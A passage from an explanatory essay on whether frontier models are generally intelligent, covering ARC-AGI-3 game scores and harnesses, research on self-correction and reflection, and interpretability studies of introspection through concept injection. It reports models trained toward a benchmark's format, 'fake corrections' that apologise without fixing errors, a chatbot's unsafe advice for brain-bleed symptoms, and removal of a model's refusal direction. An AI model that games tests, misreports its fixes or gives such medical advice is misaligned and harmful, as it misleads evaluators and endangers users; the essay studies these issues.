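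Even 62.7% is above the 48% that OpenAI estimates for an average human tester. The human estimate comes from the public games, which are easier than the private ones, so the comparison, if anything, understates Astra's lead. The results from both harnesses support the claim that Astra learns games of this kind at least as well as most people, but only one suggests that it does so almost perfectly.

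#### A harness that teaches method

Some harnesses do contribute more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe one that makes the model work a bit like a scientist:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what the next picture will be after any action.
2. The harness runs the program against everything that has happened so far and reports each wrong prediction.
3. Once the program fits, the model can search inside it for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal, without spending any actions in the real game.
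4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops at the first surprise.

On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming harness, and 99.2% in Schema. To see which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and had Claude Opus 4.8 play the ten hardest games. The full system scored 72.9%. It scored 58.8% when the model described the rules in prose instead of a program, and 52.4% when the harness no longer stopped the model's plan after something unexpected happened. Without those stops, 58% of actions came after the game had already contradicted the plan the model was carrying out.

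Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use what they know. A sceptic could take this as evidence against general intelligence, because the harness supplied the ability to drop a plan when it stops working, which is a large part of what most people mean by intelligence. Zeng and colleagues also used public games, and ARC Prize does not count scores on those because the builders of a harness may know the games. *Kepler* (2026), which describes another such harness, warns against treating its scores as results from a first encounter.

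This part of the dispute may be fading. In March, the technical report predicted that the most general ideas would move from outside harnesses into the models themselves, as writing out intermediate steps already had. By November, Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% using only the standard interface and its own notes.

### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize stuck to its earlier warning about perfect scores, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote after Astra's release that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". In the spring, ARC Prize had called its human results "the receipt" for the claim that AGI did not exist yet. The two positions are compatible if learning such games is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, though ARC Prize could appear to have changed its standard for AGI. It can no longer cite these games as something that people can learn and the best models can't.

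#### Training for the format

The more pressing worry is that the games may no longer be unfamiliar, as happened with the earlier puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it sent the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither the test nor any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colour code used in ARC puzzles. Its training data must have included a lot of ARC material.

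A company can prepare a model for a puzzle format without having the answers, which ARC Prize keeps private. It has the model invent and solve puzzles of the same type, checks the solutions with a program and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost any new puzzle resembles one the model has practised. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. That would also explain how GPT-5.6 could score 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on the games.

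ARC Prize tried to prevent a repeat by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and designing them to be unlike the public ones. Companies could still have generated thousands of similar games after March, and outsiders can't inspect their training data. Zeng and colleagues note that, with the basic official harness, no model whose training data predates the public release has scored above 30%. This could be because newer models trained on the format, or because they are simply better, as they are at most things.

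A test in another format can help distinguish between these explanations. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, consists of text games in which the player must discover hidden rules about strings of letters, numbers and symbols. Astra, released within weeks of it, won 19 of the 21 public games with a basic harness at maximum effort, and all 21 with Schema. Practice with coloured grids is unlikely to have been enough for that. Whatever Astra learned carries over at least to other games with hidden rules. This gives some support to premise 3, but not to the part about exams.

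#### What a narrow system can score

ARC Prize published the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Contestants have to run their systems offline on limited hardware, but can design them solely for these tests. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams also passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but no one won that track's $700,000 grand prize.

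*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model anyone can download, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for the games. The agent tested its ideas in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. Frieder attributes the result to the combination of many such choices. An engineer can evidently get a good score on these games with a modest model, so a good score is poor evidence of generality unless one knows how much engineering went into it.

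Systems that can't hold a conversation or pass a medical exam can solve some of the older puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that fit the examples. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that got 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

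A high ARC score doesn't by itself make a system general. Astra's case is different because the same model also programs, answers medical questions and plays games that nobody designed it for. The puzzle games provide evidence, which the exams could not, that it can learn new rules within a few hundred moves, but evidence of its breadth has to come from its other results.

#### Rules that never change

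ARC Prize also admits that the games are tidier than real life. They are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful experiment can establish a rule. A doctor who sees a drug work once has learned much less, because the patient might have recovered anyway and the next patient may react differently. The games also have a definite end, and the player finds out at once when it has completed a level. By contrast, the AI that ran the San Francisco shop had to judge for itself whether giving everybody time off was going well.

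The games also don't require players to decide what is worth doing, because the designers have already set a goal for them to discover. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of the discovery of existing rules. ARC Prize describes the purpose of the series as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and it picks each new set of tasks accordingly. The first scores on ARC-AGI-4 will therefore probably be very low, whatever the models of 2027 can do on other tasks.

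## Whether models correct their own mistakes by reflecting

A model that has just written a proof or a diagnosis gets no feedback on it, so it has to find any mistakes by rereading its work. In a puzzle game, a player who acts on a wrong theory can see the mistake in the next picture. The model saying it found a mistake is weak evidence that it did, so checking whether its answers improve is more informative.

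People use the word "reflection" for at least three procedures. In the first, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction, a user or program asks the model to review and revise its finished answer without giving it new information. In the second, a reasoning model checks its work unprompted, in the steps it writes before answering. In the third, a model revises its work after external feedback, such as a failed software test. Improvement after external feedback shows that a model can use feedback, but not that it could have found the mistake on its own.

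Second passes became popular in 2023. With Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it, often for several rounds. With Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent puts feedback on a failed attempt into words and reads them before the next one. Then Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reported that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside help, and sometimes made them worse. Some of the earlier gains had relied on information about the correct answers, according to Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*

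### The break-even condition

Whether a second pass raises a score depends on three numbers. Call the share of answers that are right at first *a*, the share of wrong answers that the model repairs *c*, and the share of right answers that it spoils *h*. The score then changes by:

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *h*

Reflection raises a model's score only if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. It gains four answers and loses four, so its score stays at 80.

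The condition gets stricter as models improve, because *c* / *h* has to exceed *a* / (1 − *a*). At 50% accuracy, the model only has to repair wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At 80%, the repair rate has to be more than four times the spoiling rate, and at 95%, which is about what GPT-5.2 scored on the Spanish exams, more than 19 times. A model at that level that repairs a fifth of its mistakes can spoil only about 1% of its right answers before its accuracy falls.

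Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these changes in September for 29 models that anyone can download. Each model answered a question, then was shown its answer and told to check it. The tests were yes-or-no questions about a passage, grade-school arithmetic problems, and questions about whether a correlation supports a causal claim. The table gives four of the results, with the change in percentage points.

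| Model and test | Right at first (*a*) | Repaired (*c*) | Spoiled (*h*) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the smaller one changed a far larger share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still gained accuracy because it had few right answers to lose, while the larger one lost accuracy because it started with eight times as many right answers as wrong ones. The smaller model's starting score is suspiciously low for grade-school arithmetic. Zhang warns that limits on answer length and the rules for extracting answers affected some results, so part of the smaller model's gain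 may only reflect a second chance to give an answer that could be extracted.

A model that switched its yes-or-no answers at random would change the same share of its wrong answers as of its right ones. The larger Llama changed its wrong answers at more than six times the rate of its right ones, so it could tell them apart much better than chance. A model's score can therefore fall even if it has a real ability to spot mistakes.

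The second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 reading results. Zhang also tried five wordings of the request on 11 models. All five lowered the average reading score, and the neutral one lowered it least. Wordings that pushed the model to switch its answer mostly made it change more correct answers to wrong ones, so some apparent reconsideration may be the model following the instruction.

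Zhang also trained a separate program to decide whether to request a revision, based on signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On the reading test, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it always revised but rose to 86.0% when this program decided. If that result holds up (Zhang calls it exploratory), the first answer contained useful information about its own reliability that the model did not use when it revised. But on the causal questions, the program kept Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, while revising every answer would have raised the score to 83.7%.

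None of the 29 models is a commercial frontier model, and the largest has 123 billion parameters. The Llama models date from 2024. Zhang's rates are therefore a poor guide to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but the break-even condition also applies to those two models.

### Spotting a mistake and repairing it

A model checking its own answer may miss a mistake or be unable to repair it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured these two failures separately, using 500 arithmetic word problems and three old models. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% and repaired 29%, so it must have repaired many of them just by solving the problem again. Because Li asked for these verdicts only on wrong solutions, the 82% could mean that GPT-3.5 is good at finding mistakes or that it would flag correct solutions just as often.

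The strongest of the three, DeepSeek-Chat, corrected only five of its 30 mistakes. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which are harder to correct. That is plausible, since careless mistakes are probably the first to disappear as models improve. But 30 mistakes are too few to establish this, and the uncertainty ranges for the three models overlap.

Models are often much better at correcting a mistake when it seems to be someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same errors in users' messages and in models' own earlier text. The 14 models in the main test, none of them reasoning models, reliably corrected the users' errors but had an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for the same errors in their own text. So they often had the knowledge to correct an error but did not apply it.

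In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this is due to labels. Chat software labels each piece of text as coming from the user, a tool, the model and so on. The researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and repeated it word for word under a different label. When the claim was labelled as a stored memory, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected it in 87% of cases, up from zero when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53% to 93%. Each figure is based on only 30 cases. Repeating the claim also makes it more conspicuous, though further tests suggested that the label had an effect of its own.

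The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so relabelling did more to make them point out errors than to improve their accuracy. Still, the result counts against the view that these models can't recognise such errors. People also find it easier to proofread someone else's writing than their own.

### Answers that a model can check

Stav and colleagues looked for tasks on which a second pass should work. In June 2026 they reported tests of five models, including logic puzzles like this one:

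(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

The model has to make each letter true or false so that every bracket is true. Here, A and C can be true and B false. With many letters, finding a solution can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed one by going through the brackets. A false bracket also shows which letters to reconsider. The puzzle therefore provides feedback that the model would otherwise need from outside.

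The table shows scores before and after the second pass, both for these puzzles and for multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Logic puzzles | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
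| Gemini Pro (3 for puzzles, 2.5 for questions) | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

On the logic puzzles, the second pass removed about two thirds of the mistakes on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 16% of its wrong answers. Its score rose slightly only because it started with many more wrong answers than right ones.

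Stav and colleagues also asked two language models to rate how easily someone could check the answers in various reasoning tasks. The higher the rating, the more a second pass tended to help (a correlation of 0.65). The second pass could do harm where there was no clear standard. In the word game Codenames, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

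These results show that at least some models can sometimes correct themselves unaided. They are weaker evidence that reviewing the first answer causes the improvement, because Stav and colleagues did not compare the second pass with other uses of the same computation, such as a fresh attempt. The strongest model they tested, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, is a generation behind Gemini 4.

### Checks inside written reasoning

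Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait, let me check" and continue for pages. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this continued reasoning. They collected 3,427 reasoning texts from each of eight models, on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another language model to mark every point where an answer appeared. They counted everything after the first answer as reflection. People who checked a sample judged 94% of the marks correct.

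More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These numbers probably understate self-correction. A model that abandons a bad approach before reaching an answer has corrected itself, but Kang and colleagues count this as part of the first try. Also, many first answers were correct, so confirming them was right.

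Kang and colleagues then trained two small models on reasoning texts cut off after the answer had appeared between one and six times, keeping the total amount of text equal. The models trained on the longest reflections scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and corrections for only 0.3. Training on reflections seems to have taught these models to solve problems, perhaps because each text showed several routes to the same answer, but hardly taught them to notice mistakes.

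Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, compared the first full solution in a reasoning text with the later ones, using five models on a school mathematics contest and a set of science questions. In all ten combinations of model and question set, later solutions replaced a right first answer with a wrong one more often than they corrected a wrong one. This conflicts with the small net gain that Kang and colleagues found, though the two teams used different models and divided the texts differently. Both found that later reasoning seldom corrects a wrong first answer.

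Jiang and colleagues also inserted messages saying there was an error. During its first solution, Qwen3-8B fixed the error 67% of the time. During later solutions, it most often made what they call a fake correction, in which it apologized and rewrote the sentence but continued from the same wrong idea.

#### The 62 failed cases

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the steps in such texts by type, mostly in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems. It gives one example of reflection that worked, from a geometry problem in which part of a triangle had a stated area of 288, but the coordinates gave the whole triangle an area of 81. The model wrote that these areas contradicted each other and that the coordinates were only for drawing the picture, then started again without them.

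Such diagnoses were rare. When DeepSeek-R1 kept checking after it had given an answer, it corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. Another reasoning model, QwQ, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the text off after that answer and used instructions and examples to make the model address what had caused the failure, what would have happened if it had acted differently, and how to change its approach. The model corrected 43 of the 62 answers (69%). This suggests that the models could correct many more of their mistakes than they usually do.

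But the researchers knew that all 62 answers were wrong, and they revealed this to the model by asking it to explain its failure. They also didn't test the prompt on right answers, which it might have made wrong. DeepSeek-R1 got 87% of the competition problems right. If the same prompt corrected 69% of the other 13% but made more than about 10% of the right answers wrong, the score would still fall. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the prompt makes right answers wrong. Simply trying again might also have fixed some of the 62 answers.

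DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, almost two years before Fable 5.2. The newer MiniMax-M2 already looked better. In its texts, self-checking was associated with correct answers, unlike in the older models, but it still rarely looked for the cause of a mistake.

### Revising open-ended work

Much ordinary work, unlike a mathematics problem with one answer, has many acceptable results and several rules to follow. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and one right answer, and it could not copy any question from the published tests.

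At first, 23% of the models' questions met the rules. The models were then told which ones had failed, wrote themselves an explanation or advice, and tried again. This time 44% of all the questions passed, which means the models fixed about 27% of the failed ones. The score could not fall, because the models replaced only questions that had failed.

When a second attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule as the first 85% of the time. About 75% would have matched by chance, because most failures were of a few common kinds. Simply trying again worked about as well as writing keywords or step-by-step instructions first. An explanation of the failure did a little better, by roughly one extra question. Reasoning models had no advantage.

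One model, o4-mini, chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and wrongly stated in its reasoning that the riddle was not in the published tests. On the second attempt, it repeated this justification and submitted the riddle again. Its reasoning included the rule against copying both times, but the rule did not change its choice.

Three language models did the grading, and they agreed only moderately with human graders. Most of the tested models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7, date from the first half of 2025, more than a year before Fable 5.2. Newer models may follow such rules much better, but the result shows that leading models at the time could criticize their own work fluently without improving it.

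### Why a failed test helps so much

Programming agents correct themselves all the time, and the difference is mostly in the feedback. Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the second-largest value in a list, counting repeated numbers once. A debugging loop might run like this:

1. The model writes a function that sorts the list and returns the next-to-last number.
2. The harness runs the tests. For the list 4, 9, 7 the function correctly returns 7. For 9, 9, 4 it returns 9, but the test expects 4.
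3. The harness passes the failing list, the expected result and the actual result to the model.
4. The failing list contains a repeated number and the other one doesn't, so the model changes the function to remove duplicates before sorting.
5. The harness runs every test again, including those that passed before. If the change has broken something, the model can go back to the old version.

The failed test reveals a mistake and provides an example small enough to trace by hand. It also changes the break-even calculation. If the model revises only programs that fail a sound test, it leaves the right ones alone, so *h* is zero and every repair raises the score. The model that started at 80% and repaired 20% of its mistakes would rise to 84% instead of staying where it was. If it could repair 20% of the remaining failures in every round, it would reach about 93% after five rounds. In practice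 the gains would shrink, because the mistakes that remain are harder. A loop like this helps explain GPT-5.4's near-perfect score in the rare programming languages once it could run its code freely.

The loop is only as good as its tests. If they let a faulty function pass, the model has no reason to look further.

A diagnosis comes with no such signal. One chatbot told someone with symptoms of bleeding around the brain to lie down in a dark room. If the user asked it to reconsider, it would have only the same description as before, with nothing to show which inference was wrong. The signal might come when the patient collapses, but that is too late. A brain scan would give better feedback, so a good doctor orders one instead of thinking harder about the same facts. Self-correction in medicine therefore depends heavily on knowing what to find out next.

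### Rewarding correction during training

Developers can try to train models to correct themselves better. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and SCoRe applies it to a pair of attempts at the same problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model scored 4.4 points higher on its second attempt than on its first. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. The larger improvement was in how rarely it changed a right answer to a wrong one, with such cases falling from 15.8% to 1.4%. Self-correction learned on one set of short programming problems also carried over to another, HumanEval, where the second attempt gained 12.2 points without any test results to guide it.

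DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded correct final answers without specifically rewarding corrections, and the model developed self-checking, including what its developers called an "aha moment". This makes sense, because a response that drops a wrong idea and reaches the right answer earns the same reward as one that was right throughout. But an unnecessary "wait" is also rewarded if the response ends in the right answer, which may be why so much of the checking that Kang and colleagues measured achieves nothing.

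Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, rewarded a model for judging its own proofs accurately. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. During training, it had to write a proof, criticise it and give it a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. The checking model also marked the proof. The quality of the proof counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. The table shows the reward when the self-criticism is otherwise sound.

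| State of the proof | Model's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | 1 | At most 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 1 | 0 |

The training always rewarded the model more for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and still more for fixing the flaw first. After this training, the model's proofs of olympiad problems kept improving over as many as eight rounds of self-criticism. With far more computation, including 64 checks of every candidate proof, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, with mathematicians grading the final proofs. The best human score was 90. When the model had not fully solved a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

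That is the strongest evidence in the group that a model can learn to find its own mistakes without anyone pointing them out. But the model needed a great deal of training in one field, starting from proofs that experts had marked by hand. Checking and solving seem to be related skills. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models that practised only checking their own answers became about as good at solving mathematics problems as models that had practised solving them, and sometimes better. They also wrote shorter reasoning.

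### Finding the first mistake

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why only some reflection works. It treats a solution as a series of steps that must all be right, as in the multistep medical cases. After a failed attempt, reflection marks one step as wrong, which makes the model less likely to choose that step again.

A driver who guesses at 20 forks in the road, each with one right and one wrong turn, gets them all right about once in a million trips. If a passenger names the first wrong turn after every failed trip, the driver needs at most 21 trips. But a passenger who comments only on the last ten forks is little help, because most trips have already gone wrong by then. Wolf and colleagues prove that in such a case the driver's chance of getting the first fork right would not improve during the first 1,023 trips.

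The proof does not require the model's feedback on its own steps to be right every time, only that the model has a reasonable chance of finding its earliest mistake after making it several times. Approving a step is riskier than criticizing one, because approval of a wrong step makes the model more likely to repeat it. This is a problem because models tend to confirm their first answers.

Jiang and colleagues observed something similar in real reasoning texts. When they corrected a later error, the original one kept causing new errors, but correcting the original slowed their spread. The theory also helps explain why programmers test small functions separately, since a mistake is easier to trace from a failure in a small function than from a failure of the finished program, which could have started anywhere.

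Wolf and colleagues assume that a model never resumes from a step it has already marked as wrong, but real models do, and the resulting loops caused many of the failures the researchers saw. Their experiments used small models, which could often find the first error in simple arithmetic and equations. On harder problems, most self-corrections barely changed the chance of success, some lowered it, and a few raised it a great deal.

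### The comparison with people

A defender of general intelligence in models can reply that it is unreasonable to demand reliable unaided self-correction from a machine when people don't have it either. People also correct themselves better with feedback. Programmers run tests, authors need editors, and scientists send their papers to reviewers. In the bat-and-ball question, anyone who answers 10 cents could check it in seconds, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Psychologists use the question because so many people don't check.

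This reply works against anyone who takes the failures as proof that models lack general intelligence. It does less to support the argument that reflection is a sign of general intelligence. That argument depends on premise 3, that what holds for people carries over to models, and self-correction in models varies enormously with the task. The same second pass fixed most of Claude Haiku's logic puzzles but made its Codenames clues worse. A model's skill at debugging its own programs is therefore little evidence that it would notice a wrong diagnosis.

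People vary too, but none of these experiments gave people the same second attempt at the same questions. Without human values for *c* and *h*, we can't say whether correcting 20% of one's mistakes is poor. The newest models also need testing, since none of these studies includes Astra or Fable 5.2. Some evidence on Fable 5.2 comes from Mollick's literature course, where it fixed every fault within minutes of being told about it but found none itself.

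## Self-knowledge in models and what it says about generality

Correcting an answer is a different ability from knowing one's own state. A pupil who works a sum a second time can correct the answer without knowing what went wrong the first time, and someone who knows that an answer was a guess may have nothing better to offer. The experiments on second passes measured only corrections.

Introspection here means a model's report of an internal state that was caused by that state. "I was unsure about the dose" qualifies only if some internal state of uncertainty led the model to produce the sentence. We can't tell whether it did from the words alone, and the same is true of a model's remarks about its mistakes.

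Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, sets four criteria for a report of this kind:

1. Accuracy: the description must be true.
2. Grounding: if the state had been different, the description would have been different too. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it learned the phrase in training and would use it whatever was happening inside.
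3. Internality: the state must influence the report from inside the model, and not through text the model has already written. A model that rereads its own strange replies and concludes that somebody has tampered with it has done only what any reader could do.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model must register the fact that it is in the state, and not merely turn the state into words. If researchers stimulate a model to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then slip into "love" without having recognised anything.

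Lindsey tests the first three directly but has only indirect evidence for the fourth.

### Concept injection

As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in dozens of successive layers. Researchers can change these numbers and leave the text alone. Lindsey's main experiment does so as follows:

1. The model reads "Tell me about bread", and the researcher records the activations just before the reply. Subtracting the average for many other words removes what all such requests have in common. What remains, *v*, is the pattern for bread.
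2. A prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it, and that only some trials contain one.
3. The researcher adds the pattern to the activations *h* in one layer, at a chosen strength α, so that they become *h* + α*v*.
4. The prompt asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, says yes, names the right concept, and says yes before it mentions the concept.

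The last condition enforces internality, because a model that had already started writing about bread could work out the answer from its own text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the nine Claude models tested, detected the injection and named the injected word on about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. Lucky guesses can't explain the 20%, because the models could have named any word. The injections also did not increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the result either.

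In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had affected the model's words, but the model denied detecting it. Even in successful trials, the evidence supports only the detection and the concept's name. The model's descriptions of what the injection felt like may be entirely invented.

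In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, the researcher inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if Opus 4.1 had written it, though it made no sense there. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When the researcher also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the model's answer evidently depended on something else as well.

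### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Other groups have since repeated the test on models that anyone can download. The table gives results from Lindsey, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026). For Qwen and Llama, each figure comes from the layer where it was highest.

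| Model | Detects an injection | Detects and names it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since the studies used different concepts and strengths. No false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%. But the gap between detecting and naming is large for every model with both figures.

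When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. It defaulted to common, concrete words, whereas an imperfect reading of the injected pattern should have produced related words, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it. They compare this to an influential account of human introspection, in which people notice something real and then make up an explanation.

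Their controls also give reason for caution. At one of the best settings, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the real question, so a tendency to agree explains only part of the result at that setting. At many other layers, it reported injections in a different model as often as in itself.

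Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma arrives at its answer. Some components promote "no" by default, and an injected pattern activates other components that suppress this default. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose almost sixfold (last row of the table), perhaps because training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts.

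In the Transformer article *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, Lindsey says the ability "emerged without training". Nobody had trained Claude to detect injections, but other training seems to matter a great deal. Before its chat training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo, another model, the ability appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

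#### A different prompt

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking whether the model detected an injection. The model could therefore detect it only through traces in its record of the earlier text. With a plain question, its probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper raised these probabilities to 39.9% and 0.8%. Even with the plain question, the middle layers carried a clear signal, but the last few layers weakened it.

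A test with the plain question would have missed this ability completely, so a failed introspection test is weak evidence that a model can't introspect. But the same document lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. When the question was vague, Qwen did best with meaningless filler text before it. Injections also changed Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so some of the effect may be a general loss of certainty.

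### What the reports depend on

In Lindsey's main experiment, something unusual happens only on trials where a concept is injected into the model's activations, so the test can't distinguish detecting the injection from detecting that something is unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials with no injection but an odd prompt, such as an instruction to be obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original test, often labelled these prompts as injections. Even with "manipulated text" as an explicit option, they could not reliably tell odd prompts from injections.

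Singh and colleagues also argue that accuracy alone cannot prove self-monitoring. For example, a one-line rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity exceeded a threshold. The rule might be right every time without representing anything about the system's own thoughts.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting anomalies can count as introspection. They argue that a report meets Lindsey's criteria if an internal change causes it by an internal route and it doesn't just translate the change into words. Their models had to say which of ten positions in a text carried an injection, or answer "none". The three models, all fairly small, averaged between 44% and 66% correct, against 10% for guessing among the positions, though the researchers had selected the concepts that worked best. One group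 of components influenced whether a model reported a change, and one or two components in a later layer influenced which position it named.

Part of this dispute is about what "self-knowledge" means. A person with a fever knows that something is wrong without knowing the cause, and most people would call that a modest kind of self-knowledge. A doctor who knows why she reached a diagnosis has much more.

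Locating a change inside a model may also be easier than it sounds. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered OLMo 3 32B's internal processing of one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the activations at the end of the text. The classifier was right 37.2% of the time even when the network's weights were random, compared with 11.1% for guessing, so even an untrained network's activations contain some information about where the change occurred. After pretraining, OLMo itself named the right sentence 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few layers later. OLMo's correct answers are real reports about an internal event, but the event leaves such an obvious trace that they are weak evidence of access to the rest of the computation.

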